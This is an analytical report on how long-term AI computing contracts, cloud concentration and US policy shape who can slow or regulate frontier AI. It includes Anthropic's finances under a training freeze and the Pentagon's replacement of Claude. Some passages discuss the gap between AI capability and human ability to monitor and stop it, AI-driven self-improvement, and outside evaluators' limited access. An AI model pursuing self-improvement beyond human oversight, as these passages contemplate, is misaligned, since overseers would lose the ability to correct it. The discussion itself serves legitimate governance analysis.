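Microsoft and OpenAI could each refuse something the other badly wanted, so neither could dictate terms. That October, OpenAI promised to buy $250 billion of computing from Microsoft, probably in part because Microsoft could withhold its consent. If so, Microsoft gave up a power it could use only once in return for years of committed purchases.

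A company that owns data centres can be in a weaker position than its customers. CoreWeave, a newer cloud company in which Nvidia has invested, presented itself as a solution to the shortage of AI computing. The financial documents for its 2025 public share sale showed heavy debts and an almost complete dependence on a few large customers, such as Microsoft, that also run their own clouds. If Microsoft moved its work to its own cloud, it would lose only some extra capacity, but CoreWeave would still owe its lenders.

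The balance of power between a state and a supplier changes over the course of a deal. Before construction, the supplier can usually go to another country, but a government that can offer speed also has bargaining power. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled a 100-megawatt data centre in the United States and found that a one-year delay would reduce its lifetime value by $543 million, more than the $441 million cost of doubling its electricity price. A government that can deliver electricity a year sooner than its rivals could therefore ask for a lot in return, such as local access to the computing capacity or a share of the revenue.

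Once the data centre is full of chips, the host country can tax it, inspect it or, in an extreme case, switch it off. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare this to the power of oil exporters. They suggest that even a single-digit percentage of the world's computing could be enough to do real harm, if the host could credibly threaten to take it offline. The comparison slightly overstates the host's power, because chips lose value every month, while an oil well keeps its value if its owner stops pumping. The supplier can also stop updating the models, and a country that shut down one data centre might never attract another.

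The party with the most power to block a project may not sign the contract. OpenAI announced its Stargate UAE project less than a week after the Trump administration agreed to give the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia access to leading American-designed chips. The Emirates could have refused to provide land and electricity, and OpenAI could have gone elsewhere. But if the US government had withheld the chips, neither could have built the project as planned.

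### The case that companies chose it

The AI Now Institute argues that large technology companies have arranged the market so that "the house always wins". Developers and their customers need computing whichever model they prefer, and they buy much of it from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. These companies control the supply if computing stays scarce, but if models become more efficient, the companies' costs fall and people may use AI more. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released a model that was much cheaper to train than rival models. Nvidia's shares fell by nearly 17 per cent in a day, while those of Amazon, Meta and Apple rose.

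The argument is right that a large cloud company can be indifferent to which developer wins, but the company still needs at least one of them to succeed. Suppose it spends $80 billion on data centres for two developers. If either captures the market, that developer pays the cloud company $100 billion. If neither finds enough customers, the company collects $30 billion and loses $50 billion. The company therefore has a very strong reason to promote demand for AI, as the institute points out. It may also lose a successful developer that becomes rich enough to arrange its own data centres, as Anthropic is now trying to do.

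This is good evidence that each company sought a strong position for itself, but weaker evidence that anyone wanted the combined result. Google owns a quarter of the world's AI computing, which was not Microsoft's aim when it invested in OpenAI. Three companies that each hoped to dominate the market now share much of it, and they may offer customers similar terms without having agreed to.

### The case that Washington chose it

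The Trump administration has openly stated that its aim for the whole AI industry is "unchallenged global technological dominance". In *The Big AI State*, a policy brief published by the research institute Data & Society in January 2026, Chen argues that the administration is using the government's money, land and diplomacy to organise the market in pursuit of this aim, rather than simply deregulating AI, as is commonly believed.

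Part of this effort consists of buying shares in companies that supply chips and minerals. Chen lists these deals.

| Company | Product | Federal money | What the government received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | Chips | $8.9 billion | 9.9 per cent of the company |
| Vulcan Elements | Processed rare earths | $670 million | $50 million of shares and a right to buy more |
| MP Materials | Rare-earth minerals | $400 million | 15 per cent of the company |
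| Lithium Americas | Lithium | $182 million in postponed debt payments | 5 per cent of the company |
| ReElement Technologies | Recycled and refined minerals | $80 million | A right to buy shares later at a set price |

These deals total about $10.2 billion. That is small compared with the roughly $670 billion that Phillips-Robins and colleagues say America's biggest technology companies plan to spend on computing this year. None of the government's shareholdings is in a frontier developer or a large cloud company. The government did not take a seat on Intel's board, and Chen sees little sign that it wants to direct the companies it partly owns, although he notes that it could pressure one by threatening to sell its shares.

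The MP Materials deal may even reduce concentration. The Defense Department guaranteed a minimum price for some of the company's products and agreed to buy the output of a new magnet factory for ten years. China processes about 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, and Akimitsu argues that no private firm will build a competing refinery if the dominant producer can cut prices until the newcomer fails. A guaranteed buyer removes that danger, so a deliberate commitment by one state can weaken another's chokepoint, at some cost to taxpayers.

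Executive action on permits probably matters more than the shares. In 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to exempt more data centres and power plants from environmental review, offer them federal land and find ways to finance them. In the Carnegie model, a three-month delay costs a 100-megawatt data centre $178 million, nearly three times as much as losing the upfront tax deduction for its equipment. If the orders shorten projects by even a few months, the time saved will be their main benefit to developers.

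The export policy provides the strongest evidence of intent. A July 2025 order set up a programme to sell foreign countries complete American AI systems, from chips and data centres to models and finished applications. Companies whose proposals the Commerce Department selects can receive public loans, guarantees, investment and insurance against political risk. Dean Ball, main author of the administration's AI Action Plan, said the programme's main purpose was to help build AI data centres in other countries.

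The order's stated aim is to reduce the world's dependence on the technology of America's adversaries. A country that buys the complete system may depend on American suppliers instead, and Chen worries that it will have less freedom to accept one part and decline another. The administration's National Security Strategy also refers to American "leverage in finance and technology". But when Chen wrote, the Commerce Department had not yet published details of the programme, so its effect on buyers was uncertain.

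The United States already hosted about three quarters of the world's advanced AI computing in May 2025, two months before the orders on exports and data centres, so these policies cannot explain how it got its lead. They are also the work of more than one president. President Biden ordered agencies to lease federal land for AI infrastructure in January 2025, and his administration created the diplomatic group that now coordinates the export programme.

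Two administrations that disagreed about much else both wanted America to lead in AI, but neither announced that it wanted three cloud companies to own so much of the hardware. A government can choose national dominance and accept whatever concentration among companies comes with it.

### Approvals that nobody adds up

Europe's small share is harder to trace to anyone's choice. In June 2025, the European Commission received 76 expressions of interest in building large AI data centres, which it calls Gigafactories. The same month, OpenAI's Stargate site in Texas received its first Nvidia chips. By December, the site was running an estimated 100,000 of them, while the Commission was still preparing its formal call for proposals.

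A new data centre can wait up to seven years for a grid connection in Germany and up to ten in the Netherlands. Officials there were deciding how to share a crowded network or whether to approve a power line, and probably nobody intended Europe to have less than 5 per cent of the world's AI computing. The US government, however, meant its export controls to hold back Chinese computing.

The approvals that allow construction are just as narrow as those that delay it. Louisiana's utility regulators can decide whether Meta's data centre needs another gas plant, but they are not required to consider whether Meta would then control too much computing. A competition authority can block a merger, but many of the commitments between companies in the industry are supply contracts rather than mergers. Akimitsu points out that a competition authority also has no power over a foreign state's refineries.

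Central banks have added up the AI industry's financial commitments, mainly to assess whether the financial system was safe. Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission have studied the partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers. But nobody has the task of working out who could set terms for whom if every planned contract went ahead.

The White House Council on Environmental Quality is helping agencies find more data-centre projects that can skip a full environmental assessment. Those assessments gave local people a chance to object, though they never measured power over the AI market. The council is therefore helping to speed up individual approvals, but no similar central body weighs their combined effect.

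*Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* identifies a related gap in AI regulation. Officials usually check whether a system is accurate, safe and fair. A tax authority's AI assistant could pass every such check and still be impossible to replace. Testing that assistant also wouldn't reveal whether every other agency depended on the same supplier. The paper recommends assessing dependence, concentration and ease of substitution before they become fixed. It offers a framework but no data, so it cannot show how often regulators act too late.

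### Would people let it happen?

Commitments can keep accumulating only while enough people accept this. Jedlička objected that accounts of gradual AI risk leave out resistance. He traces the omission to technological determinism, the belief that technology develops by its own logic and society merely adjusts. He prefers a historian's image of an invention as an open door that people may or may not decide to walk through.

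He thinks such accounts also neglect several social mechanisms. People act on what they believe about a technology, even if they are wrong. If enough customers think a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. People also organise around their interests, so workers whose jobs depend on AI companies may defend the industry against those it has displaced. Institutions differ between countries, so a single worldwide result is unlikely. Europe's labour protections, the Chinese Communist Party's control of the economy and America's lighter regulation could each lead to a different outcome.

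Jedlička develops the idea of a "social singularity" from these mechanisms. A "technological singularity" is a hypothetical point at which AI begins to improve itself explosively. A social singularity would occur if people responded to that prospect strongly enough to redirect the development, use or regulation of AI. It could come before a technological singularity and might even prevent one, so a forecast of lost control can turn out wrong because people acted on it.

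There are signs of such a response to data centres. Polls show that building them is unpopular in the United States, and legislators in Virginia, Georgia and Oklahoma have proposed bills to block new ones. But opponents often worry about electricity bills or jobs, and a ban that addresses those worries could make the concentration of power worse. Suppose existing data centres can supply 100 units of computing, customers want 120, and a newcomer plans to add 30. If voters block the newcomer, the shortage will remain, and the existing owners can raise their prices and choose whom to serve.

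Jedlička's criticism shows that gradual scenarios are incomplete, not that they are wrong. He does not specify when resistance succeeds, and he allows that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order. He also accepts that events might follow a gradual scenario for a long time before people react. By then, an option that people could easily have kept could be very hard to recover.

### How intent and drift work together

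China's dominance in gallium resulted from both deliberate investment and other countries' uncoordinated decisions. China had spent two decades investing in its refining industry. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan each stopped producing gallium when cheaper Chinese metal became available. Each exit made sense for the producer, and none of the three countries had to consider what would happen if the others left too. Their separate decisions left buyers with almost no other suppliers. Years later, Beijing chose to use its position by restricting exports.

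A similar sequence is possible in AI. American companies built most of their data centres at home largely because they could build quickly there. The US government can now decide who may use the large share of the world's computing located within its borders, even though no official planned for that share when the companies chose their sites. The companies do not have to conspire with officials for this to happen, as the plotters of an AI-enabled coup would.

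Deliberate policies can also add up to a result that none of the policymakers wanted. Suppose ten governments each build a national data centre with 100,000 chips to reduce their dependence on foreign cloud companies. Most of the million chips would probably come from the one company that supplies about 86 per cent of the world's AI processors. TSMC would package most of them, and ASML's machines would print their finest circuits. Each government would depend somewhat less on foreign clouds, but together they would have strengthened suppliers that none of them controls.

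The fifth premise, that nobody chose the overall result, is therefore true of only some results. The US government chose to restrict China's computing and to spread American systems abroad, but nobody appears to have chosen Europe's weakness or the exact group of companies that now owns most of the hardware.

The premise that nobody chose this concentration of power also becomes less true as people learn more. A regulator who approved a data centre in 2023 could reasonably say that nobody had added up the commitments, but an official who approves one now can look up many of the totals. If that official has the authority to prevent further concentration and lets it continue, the result is at least partly a choice.

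## Do the commitments make it harder to slow down or regulate AI?

Even officials who can look up the totals may hesitate to act, because a rule that slows AI development could leave developers unable to pay what they owe. For anyone worried about a catastrophe, slowing down is the most important option to keep. A country can recover from overpaying for electricity or choosing the wrong software, but it might never recover from losing control of a very capable AI system.

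Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, express the problem as a subtraction:

gap = what AI systems can do − what people can understand, monitor and stop

The gap widens whenever capability grows faster than control. Slowing capability growth gives researchers and governments time to work on control, but it helps only if they use that time. Nobody can use the formula to decide when to stop. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that there is no agreed way to measure capability or control, and that a widening gap may still leave enough control.

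### Four ways to slow down

People who call for a slowdown may have any of four measures in mind, and long-term contracts affect each differently.

| Measure | What the developer does | Effect on revenue | Effect on computing it has ordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training halt | Starts no new training runs | Existing models keep earning, but may lose customers to newer rivals | Much of it becomes spare |
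| Release hold | Keeps a finished model from customers | Existing models keep earning, but the new one brings in nothing | Training and internal use continue |
| Capability cap | Builds and sells new models only up to a limit | Can still grow | Most of it stays in use |
| Shutdown | Withdraws models that customers already use | Stops, for those models | Most of it becomes spare |

Holding back a model's release may do little to slow research, because staff can still use the model to help build its successor. Rijo reports that Anthropic told investors in November that it "may imminently meet" its definition of progress dramatically accelerated by AI.

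### How long could Anthropic afford to stand still?

Kahn quotes Anthropic's warning that it must "expand revenue rapidly in order to generate the cash flows necessary" to meet its commitments. If that were strictly true, any measure that stopped the company's growth would soon bankrupt it.

If revenue stayed at its third-quarter level of $16.956 billion, it would total about $68 billion a year. According to EconoTimes, $70.7 billion in payments is due in the twelve months from October 2026, and a total of $451.6 billion is due by the end of 2030. The remaining $380.9 billion is due over the 39 months from October 2027, an average of about $117 billion a year.

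Anthropic also had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments to draw on at the end of September. It then announced that it had received about $91.6 billion from its public share sale and another $26 billion from a private sale to seven companies, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Broadcom (Anthropic, 2026).

Anthropic must also pay its staff and other costs. AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026), a note for small investors, puts the company's margin after computing costs at 42 per cent of third-quarter revenue. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, gives an operating margin of 15 per cent, excluding pay in shares and charges for a donation scheme. The difference, 27 per cent of revenue, suggests that Anthropic spends about $18 billion a year on everything other than computing, before those two exclusions.

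| October 2026 to December 2030 | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Cash and short-term investments at the start | 131.9 |
| November share sales, before fees | 117.6 |
| Revenue, frozen | 288.3 |
| Purchase and lease commitments | −451.6 |
| Staff and other costs | −77.8 |
| Left at the end | 8.4 |

Anthropic could therefore just about reach the end of 2030 without any revenue growth. After that, its present commitments average only $30 billion a year, which the same revenue would cover along with the other costs.

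That is a thin margin for a company with such large bills, and small changes in the assumptions would remove it. The next table spreads the payments evenly within each period, but the real payments are unlikely to be even.

| Case | When the money runs out |
|---|---|
| Revenue frozen | Not before the end of 2030 |
| Revenue frozen, plus $150 billion for Google's future chips | Start of 2030 |
| Revenue halves at once | Late summer 2029 |
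| Revenue frozen, without the November share sales | Spring 2029 |
| No revenue | End of 2028 |

The $150 billion is the low end of the estimate for payments not included in Anthropic's stated total. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) also reports that total.

The share sales mean Anthropic could go at least a year and a half longer without growing, but they also gave many more people a reason to want it to grow. Investors who paid $83 a share did not expect the company to spend four years using up its cash. They have limited power to object, however, since the founders hold just over half the votes on most matters. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly and the interests of people it affects. Its suppliers have no such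 duty when they collect what Anthropic owes them.

Williams (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* that Anthropic must grow its annual revenue to hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup its spending on computing. It would need less revenue to cover its costs without drawing on its savings, about $136 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030, which is twice its present revenue.

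Other developers may have much less time. Williams notes that only two companies outside banking had more cash than Anthropic at the end of June. OpenAI's position is unknown because it has not published its contracts.

### What would make a freeze cheaper or dearer

The calculation assumes that Anthropic pays for everything it has ordered and gets no more out of it than it does today, but the company could move machines from training to serving customers. Kahn reports that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and $2.4 billion on serving customers. The research figure may include other costs, because it is hard to reconcile with the company's statement that it earns more than two dollars for each dollar of computing. Research still probably uses most of the machines, so halting training would free a lot of capacity to serve customers,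 if there were enough demand.

Revenue could also keep growing under a capability cap, because many organisations have yet to make full use of existing models. If Anthropic's revenue held steady for a year and then grew by 25% a year, its annual shortfall would fall almost to zero by late 2030, and it would have used about $104 billion of its $250 billion.

It could also cancel or renegotiate some agreements. It can leave the SpaceX deals from early 2027, which would save about $37 billion a year at full capacity. If the totals count those deals in full, leaving would cut the yearly shortfall by more than half until the deals were due to end.

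Reselling spare capacity is less dependable because the resale price depends on what other developers do. Nolan reports that short-term computing "currently costs significantly more" than computing under long contracts. A hypothetical developer that pays $10 billion a year under a long contract might therefore rent that computing out for $12 billion if it alone halted training. If every developer halted at once, they would all be trying to rent out machines, and this developer might get only $3 billion.

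A developer that halts alone may lose customers to rivals with newer models, whereas a joint halt avoids this danger because everyone's products stay as they were. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter partly to a period when its models compared less well with competitors'. Price cuts and discounts also reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Revenue still grew by 47 per cent, so being a few months behind did not ruin the company, but being several years behind could do much more harm.

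A developer that halts alone may also achieve little. If it rents its training machines to a rival, the rival can use them to train the next model.

Suppliers would keep delivering contracted computing during a pause. If a developer with 100 units of computing halted training for two years while its suppliers added another 200, it could then start a training run three times as large as any it could have managed before. People who wanted the pause to give them time for safety work would face a sudden jump instead of steady growth. A rule could limit the size of the first runs after the pause, but the developer would then have even more idle machines and an even stronger reason to oppose it.

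### What OpenAI and Anthropic proposed

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed industry-wide limits on AI models, based on a shared measure called perplexity, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). Each developer would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI reached a particular milestone.

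Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the stage in which it learns from a huge body of writing. A model that typically gives the correct next piece of text a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8. Researchers often use its natural logarithm, called the loss, which here is about 2.08. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit might, for example, forbid anyone to go below a perplexity of 6 before meeting the milestone.

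A week later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for "evolving limits" on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Downes (2026), in a brief commentary on it also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, dismissed this as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That goes too far, because an enforced threshold can delay a model even if the threshold later moves. But if developers judge their own safeguards, the developer with the largest bills will have the strongest reason to find them sufficient.

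Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. He values loss as a research tool but argues that a limit based on it would miss much of what makes models capable, be easy to game and push developers towards more reinforcement learning. In this later stage of training, a model learns to solve problems and write code by receiving rewards for good results. Two models could have the same perplexity even if one had ten times as much reinforcement learning and could do far more.

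Kaplan's objection is also relevant to the contracts. If a limit covers only pretraining, a developer can still earn money from its computing by using it for reinforcement learning or for customers. Long-term commitments therefore do little to obstruct this kind of limit, and companies should find it easier to accept than a training halt, but for the same reason it may not slow them much. Pachocki did suggest combining loss with other measurements. A broader limit would be harder to evade, but it would also leave more of the ordered computing without a profitable use.

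Neither company has offered to stop alone. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a refusal to pace the frontier unless the whole industry does. He also reads its core business plan as using AI to build better AI, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. Kaplan writes that developers must not pursue this kind of self-improvement without human oversight. The two positions are compatible as long as oversight keeps up, but a company that expects to lose by going slowly has a commercial reason not to wait for oversight to catch up.

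### When a regulator inherits the problem

A government could remove the fear of losing to rivals by imposing the same rule on everyone. It would then have to consider who else the rule might hurt.

Suppose a regulator wants to stop a developer from training more capable models. If the developer is small and its shareholders have paid for its machines, those shareholders bear most of the cost. Five years later, insurers may hold $40 billion of loans whose repayment depends on the rent the developer pays, a county may get a fifth of its budget from the developer's data centre, and hospitals may use its models to schedule operations. The models are at least as dangerous, but the same rule could now harm savers, teachers and patients.

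A regulator may hesitate for these reasons without having been captured by the industry. Interrupting a hospital's service would do real harm, and a good rule should take that into account. But the developer and its lenders created much of this exposure when they signed their contracts, and they can later use it as an argument against the rule. A company that foresees this has a reason to spread its debts and customers widely, as it would if it hoped to become too big to fail.

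Exposure should discourage a shutdown most, because a shutdown could interrupt services on the first day. A training halt threatens lenders more slowly. On the figures above, a developer with Anthropic's savings could keep paying for years. Release holds and capability caps leave existing services running. Regulators may therefore prefer rules about future models even when a model already in use is the more urgent danger. Sienicki and Sienicki list human dependence among the reasons a simple off switch may not be enough.

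Courts may have to weigh the same harms. EconoTimes reports that non-profit groups in California filed a complaint against five groups of AI developers. They want a court to bar the development or deployment of more capable systems, and to stop AI systems from researching such systems on their own. American judges usually consider hardship and the public interest before ordering a company to stop an activity, so the developers' lawyers could point to lenders and customers whom such an order would harm.

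Neither of these two cases clearly shows that exposure of this kind has already changed a rule. Louisiana's utility commission sped up its review when Entergy warned that Meta might go elsewhere, but the state feared losing a future investment, not the collapse of an existing one. The American military reportedly kept using Claude in operations after the Pentagon had broken with Anthropic. This case fits the argument better because dependence seems to have delayed an exit that officials wanted, but the dispute was not over a rule to slow AI.

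There is also evidence that the commitments do not make AI harder to slow down or regulate. The Food and Drug Administration began replacing Claude when the government ordered it to, although its staff were already using a chatbot built on Claude. The Federal Reserve still considered American banks sound in November, which suggests that lenders' exposure is not yet large enough to justify abandoning a rule to protect them.

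These cases do not establish that exposure has weakened any rule on AI safety, so this part of the argument is still an inference from incentives. Better evidence would be a draft rule that officials softened after lenders, local governments or public services objected to the cost. It would also matter whether officials abandoned the rule or only gave people longer to prepare.

### Are a few large sites easier to police?

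Concentration could also make a slowdown easier. The United States hosts about three quarters of the world's high-performance AI computing, and Google alone owns about a quarter of the world total. Inspectors could visit a hundred very large data centres far more easily than a hundred thousand small ones. Very large sites are also hard to hide, as the satellite estimate of Huawei's computing power at Horinger showed. Their owners depend on very few suppliers of advanced chips.

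Agreement is also easier when there are few developers. If each developer would halt training only if all the others did, they are in the same position as the companies that would gain only by leaving their contracts together. The more developers there are, the surer each must be of the others, so an industry of three could stop with much less mutual confidence than an industry of eleven.

Having few developers makes them easier to watch, but it also limits competition, which OpenAI's essay credits with helping to "prevent a concentration of power". A government that allowed only three developers for this reason would also leave customers with only three suppliers. If developers learn to train dangerous models with far less computing, inspecting the largest sites will no longer be enough.

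The kind of slowdown also affects what inspectors can see from outside. When a data centre shuts down, its electricity use falls and its cooling units stop. But if the company moves the machines from training to serving customers, the building may use as much power as before, so checking a training halt requires information from inside. Perplexity limits are even harder to check, because an inspector would need to test the model itself and be sure that the developer had not hidden a better one.

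Anthropic has begun to provide some of this information. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a measure of how the company divides its computing among different uses. Anthropic also promises outside evaluators access to its systems and data. It expects the figures to change if developers coordinate to slow down, so an evaluator could use them to check whether a promised halt had happened.

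That access has limits. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a non-profit group that evaluates AI, states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that there were redactions. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. This reason is sensible, but it means rivals must trust METR's judgement when deciding whether Anthropic is keeping a promise.

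The measures that outsiders can check most easily are thus among the most expensive to impose. A large shutdown might be visible in satellite images, but it could cut off customers and bankrupt a developer within a few years. A limit on perplexity would cost the developer and its lenders much less, but outsiders would need to see inside the company to check compliance.

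## Which commitments have been undone, and at what cost?

So far, we can only calculate how long a developer could survive a forced slowdown, but companies, towns and the US military have already tried to get out of smaller AI commitments. Their attempts are a test of the claim that this kind of power is nearly impossible to reverse. A successful exit is weaker evidence against that claim if the party had to make an even larger commitment to get out, or came to depend on a similar supplier.

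### OpenAI's moving target

In November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of about $1.4 trillion in computing commitments over eight years. The following February, the company told investors it was targeting about $600 billion by 2030. A July presentation, described in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026), put the figure at about $856 billion, which makes the retreat look smaller.

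The figures are hard to compare. Altman's averages about $175 billion a year over eight years. If the other two each cover the five years from 2026 to 2030, they average $120 billion and $171 billion a year, so by July OpenAI had almost returned to its original pace. Stan cautions that the February figure covered "compute" while the July one covered computing power and infrastructure, so part of the rise may come from a wider definition.

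OpenAI could change these numbers without being released from any contract, because a target is not binding and a company can lower it by dropping deals it has not yet signed. AIStockWire's count of $730 billion in OpenAI contracts is already above the February target, though that count includes upper limits and perhaps payments due after 2030.

In July, OpenAI also expected to use $278 billion of cash by the end of 2030, down from $305 billion in a May forecast. Stan explains that spending can rise while cash use falls because partners finance much of the construction. For example, if OpenAI buys $10 billion of machines, it pays the full amount at once. If a partner buys them and charges OpenAI $2.5 billion a year for five years, OpenAI pays only $2.5 billion in the first year but commits to paying $12.5 billion in total. A developer may therefore use less cash now while committing to spend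 more overall.

The plan assumes revenue of $350 billion in 2030, nearly ten times this year's $36 billion. If growth falls short, OpenAI may have to renegotiate signed contracts, and outsiders will then learn how firm they are.

### Microsoft gives up its exclusive rights

OpenAI got out of a signed agreement that made Microsoft its exclusive cloud provider. In January 2025 Microsoft accepted a right of first refusal instead, so OpenAI had to offer it any new computing business before going elsewhere. Microsoft gave up that right in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured and promised to buy $250 billion of Azure services. In April 2026 the companies agreed that OpenAI could also sell its products through any cloud.

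OpenAI gets computing for its $250 billion, so the cost of its exit is only the extra amount it pays by buying from Microsoft instead of the cheapest alternative. If OpenAI would have bought $200 billion of computing from Microsoft anyway, and a rival would have supplied the other $50 billion's worth for $40 billion, the exit cost $10 billion. The cost could be far higher if demand for AI collapses and OpenAI no longer needs the computing.

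OpenAI can now choose among several suppliers. AIStockWire counts about $300 billion in OpenAI contracts with Oracle, $250 billion with Microsoft and about $180 billion with others. That gives a score of roughly 2,900 to 3,500 on the concentration index that Akimitsu used, about the same as if OpenAI had three equal suppliers. The true figure may differ, because OpenAI may never spend some of this money.

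Power over OpenAI therefore spread, mostly to other companies large enough to build data centres for it. But its commitments did not shrink. OpenAI removed a restriction on where it could buy by promising to buy more. This supports the first premise, that commitments accumulate, but counts against the idea that nobody can leave.

### The Pentagon replaces Claude

In July 2025 the Pentagon hired the AI developers Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (Albon, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, 2025). Anthropic's contract was worth $200 million, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic prohibited the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

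Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes how the Defense Department's relationship with Anthropic ended. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Hegseth directed his department to label the company a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier from defence work.

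The Pentagon found a replacement for Anthropic much faster than it could make the switch. Scientific American reports that within hours of the blacklisting, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on the military's classified networks. On 6 March the Pentagon ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days. Eleven days later its chief AI officer said it would take more than a month even to start moving away from the tools in use in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

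Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that about 90 per cent of the work on classified systems had moved by 10 September. BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reported in early October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools. The exit had taken just over seven months, about a month longer than President Trump had allowed.

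Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that Michael admitted the Pentagon had made a mistake by being "solely reliant on one model". Yet the Pentagon had already held contracts with three other developers for months. A contract with a second supplier is of little use as an alternative until somebody has installed the supplier's model, tested it and obtained security approval.

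Officials also kept the software around the model when they replaced it, as they did with the Food and Drug Administration's chatbot. The military had used Claude through Maven, Palantir's platform for analysing intelligence data. Michael said that the work on Maven had moved to other models months before September. Palantir kept its position there when Anthropic lost its own.

#### Who paid?

Anthropic lost a contract worth little more than 1 per cent of its revenue in one recent quarter. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the company told the court that cancellations by other customers could cost it hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. But in April the judges called the financial risk "relatively contained".

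The government paid for the migration, but officials gave reporters no total. They disagreed about the result. Michael, who had led the negotiations with Anthropic and so was not neutral, said Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours on government systems. That official blamed the Pentagon portal's lack of features such as AI agents, not the models that had replaced Claude.

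The break would have been more disruptive if Anthropic had switched Claude off at once, but the Pentagon required it to keep providing the model for up to six months. Dario Amodei said Anthropic did not want to deprive troops of important tools during combat, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). A customer with less power over its supplier, or with a less cooperative supplier, might not get that time.

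#### What the courts have decided so far

The Pentagon used two different laws against Anthropic, and judges have reached opposite conclusions about them. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one designation in August as "unlawful retaliation". The government had also banned defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the record justifying these measures "slim". But Lin did not order the Pentagon to keep Claude. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that a customer may reject a supplier's terms, but the government may not use its other powers to punish the supplier for refusing.

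On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, reports that the decision lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and bar its use in defence work. The majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the military cannot rely on AI "trapped in amber". On this reasoning, a supplier keeps influence over a customer that needs updates, even if it cannot switch the product off remotely.

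Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it. A victory would not by itself return Anthropic's models to the military's systems, since the Pentagon could still choose others.

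#### Did power spread?

The Pentagon had relied on one supplier's model but now uses models from several. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) describes the same change on the portal for ordinary military staff.

The government also gained power over its suppliers. Judge Karen Henderson warned in dissent that Anthropic's replacement could face the same choice between accepting the Secretary's demands and being officially labeled a security risk. Suppliers still have some room to bargain. OpenAI first accepted the Pentagon's terms, but after the public and its own staff objected, it added limits on surveillance like those Anthropic had wanted.

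Because the designation made contractors leave together, it also removed the fear of leaving alone that kept the three companies in the earlier example from leaving. Some contractors may have preferred to stay, though.

The Pentagon's exit is strong evidence that a customer can leave a deeply embedded AI supplier, but much weaker evidence that an ordinary customer could. A hospital, unlike the Pentagon, cannot order its contractors to switch, require months of continued service or attract a replacement within hours.

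### Places that refused

Towns have rejected proposed data centres more often than they have removed existing ones. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing the site of a large project. Annexation would have given the project city water. The developer then planned to build outside the city limits, with electricity from the same utility. That October, Microsoft dropped a proposed data centre in Caledonia, Wisconsin, after residents objected, and said it would look for another site in the area.

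These councils and residents succeeded when refusing meant giving up only future tax revenue, which no public budget yet depended on. The developers lost the time and money they had spent on planning. The company did not give up on building in the region in either case, so the main effect was to change who would live beside the data centre.

The 2026 pause on data-centre permits in Texas and the local votes in Ohio are further examples of public resistance. These measures can hold back projects that still need approval, but they do not release anyone from a contract already in force. Ohio's large-load tariff addresses a different problem by making data centres pay if they leave.

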